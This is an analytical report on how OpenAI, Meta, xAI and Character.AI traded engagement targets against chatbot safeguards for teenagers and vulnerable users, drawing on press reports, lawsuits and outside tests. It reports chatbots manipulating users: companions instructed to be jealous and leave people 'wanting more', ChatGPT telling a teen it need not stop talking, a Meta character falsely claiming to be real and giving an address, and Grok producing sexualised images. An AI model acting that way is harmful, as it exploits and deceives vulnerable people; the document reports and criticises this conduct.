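To produce such figures, OpenAI writes detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like, has clinicians check them, and uses them to classify conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety team analysed a statistical sample after GPT-5's release. The three groups overlap because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change significantly as its definitions and methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable.

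A weekly share is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6% if different people did each week. The actual figure is somewhere between the two, and OpenAI has not published data that would narrow the range.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. The two figures don't conflict, because the studies cover everyone who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted only people whose messages showed signs of distress in one week. The estimates also don't establish how much of the distress ChatGPT causes, since some people in any group this large will be psychotic or suicidal.

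The figures also don't show whether GPT-5 left users better off, because OpenAI gave no equivalent figures for the months when GPT-4o was the default. OpenAI did measure the model's replies, and found that in real conversations the October version of GPT-5 broke the company's guidelines about 65% less often than the August version on psychosis, mania and suicide, and about 80% less often on emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies. These improvements are substantial, but the quality of replies is only a proxy for how users fared.

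### Code Orange

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo listing goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

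Two months earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and had presented return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. The goal in the memo doesn't contradict this, since daily active users rise when people return more often and no goal for time spent has been reported, but daily use had become an internal target with a deadline.

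New users also count towards the target. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 800 million in 2025 to more than 900 million by February 2026, a rise of at least 12%. If daily use grew at a similar rate, OpenAI could have met the target without any existing user coming back more often.

The memo is good evidence that OpenAI wanted more daily use when the head of ChatGPT considered the safer model unpopular, but not that the company weakened any particular safeguard to get it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that Turley or the memo mentioned break reminders, crisis referrals or sycophancy tests. It is unclear whether Turley blamed the safety changes for the model's poor connection with users. The word "safer" appears in the reporters' paraphrase, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. Competition may have worried him more than safety did. OpenAI later declared a "code red" over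 rival models, particularly Google's Gemini 3, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*.

If OpenAI relaxed any safeguard, it was most likely the less friendly personality. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries link the two events and write that OpenAI hopes the choice will keep people coming back. This is their interpretation, and they don't say whether the memo came before or after Altman's post. That month OpenAI also announced the improved version of GPT-5 and added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, which doesn't fit well with a general retreat from safeguards.

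Quiroz-Gutierrez uses an estimate of 100 million daily users, which is probably low, so the planned 5% gain would be five million people. If all 1.2 million people with signs of heightened attachment had stopped using ChatGPT, the loss would have been less than a quarter of that gain. This suggests that OpenAI could have protected those people specifically and still met its target, whereas changing how ChatGPT talks to everybody could have made it miss.

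### Adult mode

OpenAI's restrictions on erotic content predate ChatGPT. In 2020 the app Replika, which lets people create AI friends, ran on OpenAI's technology, and many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some OpenAI employees considered the arrangement risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content.

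In October 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would allow erotic conversations for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the post surprised staff. OpenAI had introduced its council of outside experts on wellbeing only hours earlier. Altman defended removing the safeguard as a matter of adults' freedom, a principle some employees had supported since the days of Replika, but he also suggested that the change would boost growth and revenue.

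OpenAI planned to launch the mode in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. The council's members unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed them in January. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". In early March OpenAI postponed the launch but insisted that it would still release the mode. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

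In practice the council could only advise OpenAI, so its objection alone was not enough to stop the plan. OpenAI had already told the members that it would go ahead despite their concerns, and it kept the plan for weeks afterwards.

Age detection probably mattered more. At times the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, some 12 million of them could have reached erotic chats. The Next Web reports a different measure, saying the system might misclassify about 10% of all users. OpenAI could have let fewer minors through by requiring proof of age from everyone, but that would have made access harder for adults and reduced the commercial benefit.

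Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of illegal acts that were hard to filter out. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web infers that this objection may have been decisive. The timing offers some support, since OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week and was pulling back from consumer experiments generally. In early March, the company itself had cited other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems.

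No report ranks these reasons. Concern for users' wellbeing was one of them, but it prevailed only once the mode also looked difficult, legally risky and not very profitable. The case shows that OpenAI will give up some growth, though the people who objected to the risk expected little growth from the mode. OpenAI sensibly plans long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides on the mode. It wants evidence before it removes a safeguard, whereas Instagram executives wanted strong evidence before they adopted one.

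### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI gathered its protections for users aged 13 to 17 into one default experience. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the experience covers anyone who gives an age in that range or whom the software estimates to be under 18. The model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Families can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

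Teenagers also get their own break reminder, which appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The reminder is also meant to tell them that they don't have to answer ChatGPT straight away, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. This message is useful for young teenagers who feel rude for leaving a conversation.

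Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the most thorough outside test. Staff ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The model reliably refused sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm. But in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw only two break reminders, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new ones may never see one.

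ChatGPT also undercut the idea of taking a break. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also agreed to talk all night, though it noted the importance of sleep.

Removing engagement cues can also remove safety checks. Before the launch, 28% of ChatGPT's replies to prompts that warranted a crisis referral ended with a question, compared with 2% afterwards. Closing questions keep people talking, so a designer who wanted to discourage long sessions might well remove them. But many of these questions were safety checks, such as asking whether the teenager felt faint. The new replies lacked these checks and still ended with offers to continue, which also keep people talking. OpenAI has not explained the change, and it may have had nothing to do with engagement.

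The results on crisis referrals are more mixed than the verdict suggests. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 prompts warranted a referral. The z values here come from the same formula as the hypothetical test of a break reminder. They are approximate because they assume the prompts are independent.

| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 2.2 |
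| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% | 0.7 |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | −2.4 |

The fall in hotline referrals and the rise in referrals to adults are both larger than chance would usually produce, but the small fall in the middle row could easily be chance. ChatGPT had partly replaced hotline referrals with referrals to adults, which is bad for a teenager whose parents are the problem but reasonable for many others. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused any of these differences.

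OpenAI disputes much of the report. Its replies to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, and to the testers themselves vary in strength:

- Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts without triggering an alert to a parent. OpenAI says that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that, so the delay can't explain every failure. OpenAI also added the requirement to its help pages only after seeing the findings.
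- Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13. OpenAI says its software can take up to two weeks and applies some extra protections meanwhile. The test lasted seven days, so this is a fair objection, although two weeks is a long time for a child in trouble.
- OpenAI says its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the period. That may be right, because real conversations differ from test prompts, but Fried reports no figures that would allow anyone to check.
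- A teenager can leave the tutoring mode during Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from a message. OpenAI calls this intentional and says it consulted teenagers and education experts. It is a nudge, then, and parents who expect a lock have misunderstood it, perhaps because of how OpenAI advertised it.

Quiet Hours is much stricter than the break reminder. It blocks ChatGPT for the whole period unless the teenager changes the device's time zone. So OpenAI was willing to offer a limit that stops use, but only to families who switch it on. The default protection for every teenager is the break reminder, which testers hardly ever saw.

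None of this reporting attributes the weaknesses to engagement. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute that ran the tests, blamed an announcement made before the engineering was ready. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which if anything makes its harsh verdict more credible.

The tests found one direct link between product metrics and distressed users. A tester posed as a teenager who hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices. Deep into the conversation, ChatGPT showed two replies and asked which one the user preferred. If OpenAI counts such answers, people having a psychotic episode are helping to choose the next version of ChatGPT. The company could exclude these conversations from its preference tests and lose very little data, since it estimates that they involve about one message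 in 10,000.

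## Meta's AI characters and xAI's Grok

When Instagram considered private accounts for teenagers, its growth team forecast how many users it would lose. No comparable forecast or test has become public for Meta's AI characters, the chatbots with names and personalities on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, or for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to people who worked at each company, its leader wanted a more popular chatbot, and the limits on the chatbot became looser. Outsiders have to rely mostly on what the leaders reportedly said to judge whether engagement was the reason.

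### Zuckerberg's complaint about boring chatbots

Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation. In 2023, hackers at the Defcon conference competed to make several companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals' but also duller. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that product managers then told staff Mark Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta loosened the limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

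The Reuters report *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) tells a similar story from 2024. Two people who had worked on the chatbots said that Zuckerberg scolded managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and was displeased that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

The complaint that the chatbots were boring may have been about engagement, since people stop using a boring chatbot. Current and former employees took it that way, telling Horwitz that Meta's chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on boosting engagement. The Journal's sources also said the company had wanted the chatbots to be as engaging as possible, though "engaging" can mean interesting as well as heavily used. Staff gave engagement as the reason for the looser limits, but Zuckerberg is not on record as doing so, and nobody has produced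 a message in which he mentions sessions, time spent or daily users.

The two articles are also not fully independent. Jeff Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that he had worked on the project on chatbots and children at both the Journal and Reuters, so the articles may share some sources.

There is better evidence that Meta's managers knew a stricter limit would reduce engagement. Product staff had tried and failed to interest people in using the characters for holiday plans, sport and homework. The main use was still companionship, often with romantic overtones. A limit on romantic chat would therefore have affected what many people came for, and managers could have seen this without an A/B test. According to the Journal, the product's leaders said they were comfortable with the balance they had struck between usage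 and propriety. This is the closest any of the accounts comes to describing an explicit trade-off between engagement and a safeguard, although the wording is the newspaper's.

### The messages from early 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Internal messages about Meta's chatbots became public in that case on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes the most important ones.

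| Date | Author | What the message reports or argues | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, and Antigone Davis, global head of safety | Meta should not let adults create romantic characters who are under 18 | It "sexualizes minors" |
| February 2024 | An employee whose name is blacked out | Zuckerberg wants to block explicit chats for at least younger teenagers, and romance between adults and under-18 characters | None |
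| 20 February 2024 | Author of a meeting summary | Zuckerberg wants Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to allow adults racier conversation | "general principles of choice and non-censorship" |
| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls, and staff are working on romance chatbots that under-18s may use | "Mark decision" |
| Not given | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Meta's approach to sexualised companions is unwise | The products' reputation and a backlash from society |

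Nobody in these messages gives engagement as a reason. Torrez argues that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations, but Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with the staff about romantic characters who are under 18. They disagreed about how restrictive the other rules should be and whether parents should get a switch.

The evidence about Zuckerberg's decision on the switch is indirect. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", and that the leaders of the generative AI group refused, "stating Mark decision". The documents cited in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) passes on a warning from a reader with long experience of a large company that managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to get what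 they want.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". Stone also objected to Reuters' headline because, according to one of the documents, Zuckerberg asked for explicit conversations with young people to be blocked. His objection is fair about explicit chats, but it doesn't address non-explicit romantic chats, older teenagers or the parental controls.

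The only reasons for looser rules that the messages attribute to Zuckerberg are choice and non-censorship. He made much the same argument about Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters. However, the summary says that the "narrative should be framed around" these principles, which suggests a way to present the decision and may not be why he made it. The principles also don't fit well with the refusal of parental controls, which would have given teenagers less choice but their parents more.

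Engagement doesn't explain that refusal very well either. If parents had used the switch as rarely as young Instagram users hid their like counts, about one teenager in 29 would have lost access to the chatbots. Meta may have feared that far more parents would use it, or that offering it would suggest the product was dangerous. The company could have tested how many parents would use it, though perhaps not for long enough. In the trial's second phase, the judge cited testimony from Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation algorithms, who had found that "very short-term experiments" were common practice at Meta (First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026)).

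A message giving the reason may still exist. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won access to the chatbot records on 7 November 2025, over Meta's objection that this was "entirely infeasible" so late in the case. By the timetable in that objection, the state then had only about a month left to gather evidence.

Later decisions were mixed. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg asked managers in autumn 2024 why the chatbots needed such strict guardrails, and said, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this". This sounds like fear of losing to competitors, which is close to a concern about engagement but broader. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companionship chatbots to older teenagers. Late that year, after safety staff enlisted more senior executives, he approved barring accounts registered to teenagers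 from chatbots made by other users. The Journal bases its account of that approval on employees and documents from the time, so it is better supported than most of the story. Meta denied that Zuckerberg resisted adding safeguards.

### The rules for training

Many of the limits on a chatbot come from its training. Meta set its limits in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which staff and contractors used to decide which replies were acceptable. Horwitz told Hendrix that an acceptable reply was one Meta would not adjust the model to prevent, even if the reply was not a good one. A single permissive entry in such a document can therefore remove a safeguard from every conversation.

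Until August 2025 the standards allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports a different explanation, that the passages were hypotheticals rather than actual policy.

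Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, and Horwitz describes it as an operational document the company used in training. That makes a mistake less likely, though mistakes can survive in a document of that length. The messages from March 2024 also describe staff working on romance chatbots for under-18s, so at least some employees thought the company had intended to allow them. The published extracts show what Meta permitted but not why, and the connection with engagement is again the employees' interpretation.

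The August changes concerned children. Meta kept romantic role-play for adults, and the standards did not stop chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meeting. Horwitz describes a 76-year-old man who had had a stroke and suffered bouts of confusion. He died after a fall on his way to visit a Meta character that had told him it was real and given him an address. Meta declined to comment on the death. Four months after the death, Horwitz found that Meta's characters were still telling users they were real. Requiring chatbots to say they are chatbots when asked would probably reduce Meta's engagement only a little, except among people who keep talking because they believe they are talking to a person.

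### Meta's own tests

Meta did test whether its chatbots followed its rules. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University who was an expert witness in the New Mexico case, cited internal tests in which the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time (NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*). That figure is the worst result, not an average. According to the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), the product had not been released, so the figure doesn't show how often teenagers saw forbidden material. If Meta held the product back because of the results, the tests worked as intended, and the figure supports Meta's case as much as the state's.

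The evidence about released chatbots is less favorable. A Meta employee wrote in an internal note that the company's AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even if a user claimed to be 13. The Journal found the same in hundreds of test conversations that began in January 2025, some using accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and the use it described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It still made a tamer version of its assistant for teenagers.

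Meta's complaint is a weak reason for not having a safeguard, though it would be a good objection if the Journal had claimed to measure how common such chats were. Teenagers do try to get round rules, as Meta itself argued at length in New Mexico when discussing age checks. The First Judicial District Court judge noticed the inconsistency and ordered Meta to keep minors out of romantic chats with its chatbots, finding such misuse "reasonably expected". DW reports that Meta will appeal.

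### The suspension of January 2026

In October 2025, Meta promised parents a version of the switch that Zuckerberg had reportedly rejected. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters from early 2026. The switch was narrower than the one staff had requested because Meta's general assistant would stay on. Meta said teenagers could already use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

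On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks. The suspension covers users who give a teenager's date of birth and those whom Meta's software classifies as likely teenagers. Meta said it was developing a new version of the characters. A spokesperson told The Verge (2026) that the company did not want to build the parental controls for both the old and new versions.

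This is a sensible engineering reason, and it would explain why Meta chose to pause access rather than miss its own deadline for the controls. But Oreskovic (2026) points out in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* that Meta disclosed the suspension quietly, in an update to an old blog post, days before the New Mexico trial. The disclosure also came three days before the internal messages became public. Legal pressure is therefore a plausible reason, but this is an inference.

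Meta has published no estimate of how much use it gave up. The loss was probably small for the company overall, since the Journal had reported in April 2025 that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among its three billion users. Still, a complete suspension is stricter than anything the safety staff are known to have proposed in 2024. Without a published test, a company can quickly drop a safeguard or impose one when a trial is about to start, so the lack of a test doesn't always favour engagement.

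### "User active seconds"

Elon Musk left his role in the US government in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI's offices. Two people told the Washington Post that he promoted a new metric in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok. The Post's February 2026 investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X.

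Time spent and retention can lead to opposite decisions about the same safeguard. xAI has not published its formula, but average time per user can be broken down as

$$T = a \times v \times s,$$

where $a$ is the share of users who are active on a given day, $v$ is the number of visits each active user makes, and $s$ is the average number of seconds per visit. Retention affects $a$, while a break reminder mainly affects $s$. Suppose a company tests a reminder and, separately, a companion that protests when people try to leave:

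| Version | Active on a given day | Visits per active user | Seconds per visit | Seconds per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing product | 50% | 2 | 600 | 600 |
| With the reminder | 50% | 2 | 480 | 480 |
| With the clingy companion | 48% | 2 | 750 | 720 |

If the company requires only that the active share fall by no more than one point, it will release the reminder but not the clingy companion. If it releases whatever raises time per user, it will make the opposite choice, because the companion raises that time by 20% and the reminder lowers it by 20%.

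These numbers are invented, but engagement metrics have also diverged in real experiments. Chai tested two single-signal models, and the one that lengthened conversations more improved retention less. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on goodbyes, a chatbot's claim to exist solely for the user kept people longer, so it looks better if only seconds are counted, but it also made readers much more inclined to quit the app.

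It also matters whether a metric is a guardrail or a target. A team that stays within a guardrail has no further reason to care about the number. With a target, every extra second of use counts as progress, so the target influences which ideas people propose as well as which ones survive a test. TikTok used time as a guardrail for its screen-time tools. A team at xAI that took Musk's metric as its target would have had little reason to propose such a tool.

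Grok is both a companion chatbot and an assistant. Time spent has some merit as a measure for companions, which are partly entertainment, because people usually spend longer on entertainment they enjoy. It is a worse measure for assistants, because a clear answer ends the conversation while a confusing one prolongs it, much as Bing's bug made people search more.

Measuring retention instead of time spent would not remove the problem. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the best way to sustain either "number of minutes per session or sessions over time" is to prey on people's desire for validation. A possessive character may put some users off, but a flattering one can do well on both measures.

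### The companions' instructions

A few weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The Post obtained the instructions for Ani and other companions from the source code of Grok's website and verified them. Ani's instructions described the character as extremely jealous, possessive of the user and expecting "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions called for a connection that would leave people "wanting more right now". A third set recommended a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

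xAI's written instructions for Grok show an intent to keep users engaged. Jealousy could be mere characterisation, and filling silences could be ordinary good hosting, but "wanting more right now" describes an effect on the user. The instructions are stronger evidence of design than the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, which found emotional pressure but couldn't establish whether anyone had designed it. However, nobody has shown that whoever wrote the instructions had "user active seconds" in mind, or that the instructions replaced an earlier safeguard.

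xAI could easily have tested them. Instructions of this kind are plain text, so a company can delete the lines about jealousy for a random half of users without retraining anything. It could then compare how often people said goodbye more than once, how late at night they were still talking and whether they came back. If xAI ran such a test, it has not published the results.

### Looser limits and a very small safety team

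xAI also changed how it trained Grok. Its human data team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's output so that the model improves. The company had at first advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, so as not to teach the chatbot to produce it. According to two people, that protocol had changed by summer 2025, and an employee who worked on Grok's audio said the team regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations. The human resources department told the data team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with such material.

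The Post presents these changes as part of Musk's push to make Grok more popular. That is plausible, and some employees thought at the time that xAI was now willing to produce whatever might attract and keep users. But no document or quotation in the article gives engagement as the reason for changing the protocol. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because staff received a waiver about working with sexual content weeks before Musk officially left government, and so before the meetings about seconds that the Post describes. Musk also had other motives for loosening limits. He had marketed Grok from the start as edgy and as an alternative to "woke" competitors, and he might have wanted fewer restrictions even if they didn't reduce use.

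Few people at xAI were in a position to object. For most of 2025 its AI safety team had two or three members, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons, so the effect of a jealous companion on a lonely user may not have been its responsibility. A team that small could hardly have also produced estimates of users' distress like OpenAI's, so xAI may have had no measure of harm to weigh against the seconds users spent with Grok.

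According to two people, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

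xAI could not have detected this harm from time spent or retention. The people in the pictures were often not the ones using Grok, so their distress would not appear in its usage figures. Every picture somebody made of them still counted as use.

### What xAI changed

After the outcry, xAI restricted image generation to paying accounts, which critics said amounted to charging for the abuse. X said it would stop users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app afterwards. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that Grok's operating principle was to obey the law of each country. xAI also began recruiting for its safety team, including for a role building software to detect abuse and threats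 to children.

During the scandal, Grok reached the top ten free apps in Apple's store, and its average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. The Post takes this as a sign that Musk's push had worked in at least one way. But downloads measure how many people try an app, so they don't show whether Ani or the looser limits kept anyone using Grok for longer. These figures also reflect weeks of news coverage and a new model that Musk was promoting.

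The changes the Post lists concern images and staffing, and none affects the companions' instructions or the use of "user active seconds". Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions, and X did not respond to a separate set of questions.

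## Safeguards imposed from outside: Character.AI, state laws and court orders

A retention test matters less when a company has to ship a safeguard whatever the result. Lawsuits, statutes and court orders can force a company to do this, although they usually leave it a lot of freedom over how to build the safeguard. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters. It was under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, although no law or court required the change. No other chatbot company is known to have given up as much use.

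### Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers

In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists the safety measures Character.AI had announced by then. The company announced several of them soon after families sued.

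| Lawsuits | What Character.AI announced |
| --- | --- |
| 22 October 2024: the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide | Same day: a crisis-line pop-up, a model for minors with less suggestive content, a clearer disclaimer and a notice after an hour-long session |
| 9 December 2024: two Texas families | 12 December 2024: minors may use only characters that staff have reviewed |
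| 15 and 16 September 2025: three more families | 29 October 2025: a daily time limit for minors, then an end to open-ended chats |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced the announcements. However, retraining a model takes longer than an afternoon, so Character.AI must have started work on the first set of measures before the first lawsuit. In March 2025 the company also began sending parents a summary of how long their children used the app and which characters they talked to. Kentucky objects that the summary left out what the characters said, and that a teenager could stop the summaries by changing the email address on the account.

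The October 2025 decision went much further. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, then end these chats by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company said one reason for the decision was regulators' questions about what teenagers see.

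Character.AI expected to lose users. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, said "some users will churn", meaning leave, according to Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*. Although he ran a chatbot entertainment company, Anand also told the New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment", as *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports. This is one of the few cases in which a company openly accepted a loss of use for the sake of a safeguard.

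The two-hour limit would have affected only the heaviest users. Kentucky cites more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month, or about 100 minutes for each of the roughly 20 million monthly users. Someone who chatted for two hours every day would use 3,600 minutes a month. Ending open-ended chats affected every user the company could identify as a teenager, including those who had used the app for ten minutes a week.

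Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the decision a "good first step" but worried about what would happen to young people who suddenly lost a character they depended on. The falling time limit may have helped by giving them a few weeks to cut down. Jain also pointed out that the features that create dependence remained in place for adults.

### How many users were minors

Anand said that less than 10% of users reported being under 18, which matches figures from the company's own records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice to a court in which dozens of states cited those figures from Kentucky's complaint. People in the United States had created more than 21.6 million accounts by March 2025, according to the notice, and more than 2.1 million of these (9.7%) had a declared age under 18.

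But both figures depend on the birth dates users entered when they signed up. Kentucky says that until late 2025 the app accepted any birth date without checking it. A 14-year-old who wanted fewer restrictions only had to claim to be 20. The states therefore think the company probably classified many minors as adults.

Nobody has published a better count, but Instagram offers a rough comparison. According to an internal Instagram document, 30 to 40% or more of its teenage users had registered as adults. If the same was true at Character.AI, the 2.1 million declared minors were only 60 to 70% of all minors there, and the real number was between 3 million and 3.5 million, or 14 to 16% of accounts. The share could be higher still, because Character.AI's restrictions gave teenagers a reason to lie about their age.

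The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell how strict the ban was. A ban that covers only people who admit to being 15 has little effect on the company and protects few of those who lie. Character.AI announced a system for estimating ages along with the ban, but Kentucky calls it ineffective and says children could still get in with a false birth date. The state's complaint cites a *60 Minutes* investigation in which researchers did this after the October announcement, though it isn't clear whether the ban had taken full effect by then. According to LegalReader, the company replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires", which was true of the ban but doesn't address the criticism of its enforcement.

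### Use before and after the ban

The available figures suggest that use of Character.AI fell sharply, but they don't show how much of the fall came from the ban. In October 2025, Anand put the number of monthly users at about 20 million. A year later, the Polish article *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (iMagazine, 2026) put it at 12 million. If both figures measure the same thing, the service lost 8 million users, or 40%.

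Self-declared minors could account for at most 2 million of those, and only if all of them left. Some of the others may have been teenagers whom the age checks caught posing as adults. But adults had reasons to leave too. 404 Media's *lobotomized character ai is showing what ai enshittification looks like* describes complaints about the many advertisements, content filters, age checks and a new model that one user called "lobotomized". These changes, some of them safeguards and others attempts to save or make money, arrived within months of one another.

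The counts are also unreliable. Coinlive reports 28 million monthly users around the time of the ban, well above Anand's figure. The company could have measured the ban's effect on user numbers by introducing it at different times in different countries and comparing them. But that would have left some teenagers unprotected for longer, which would have been hard to defend while families were suing.

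### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". People could easily conclude from this that protecting teenagers ruined the company, and other companies might well cite the case to argue against strict safeguards.

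The company's finances don't support that conclusion. Colin Adams, then chief executive, gave the figures below in a declaration to the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises them from reporting by 404 Media. The 2026 costs are monthly averages calculated from eight-month totals.

| | Millions of dollars a month |
| --- | --- |
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
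| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue in the best month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources in the best month | 5.3 |
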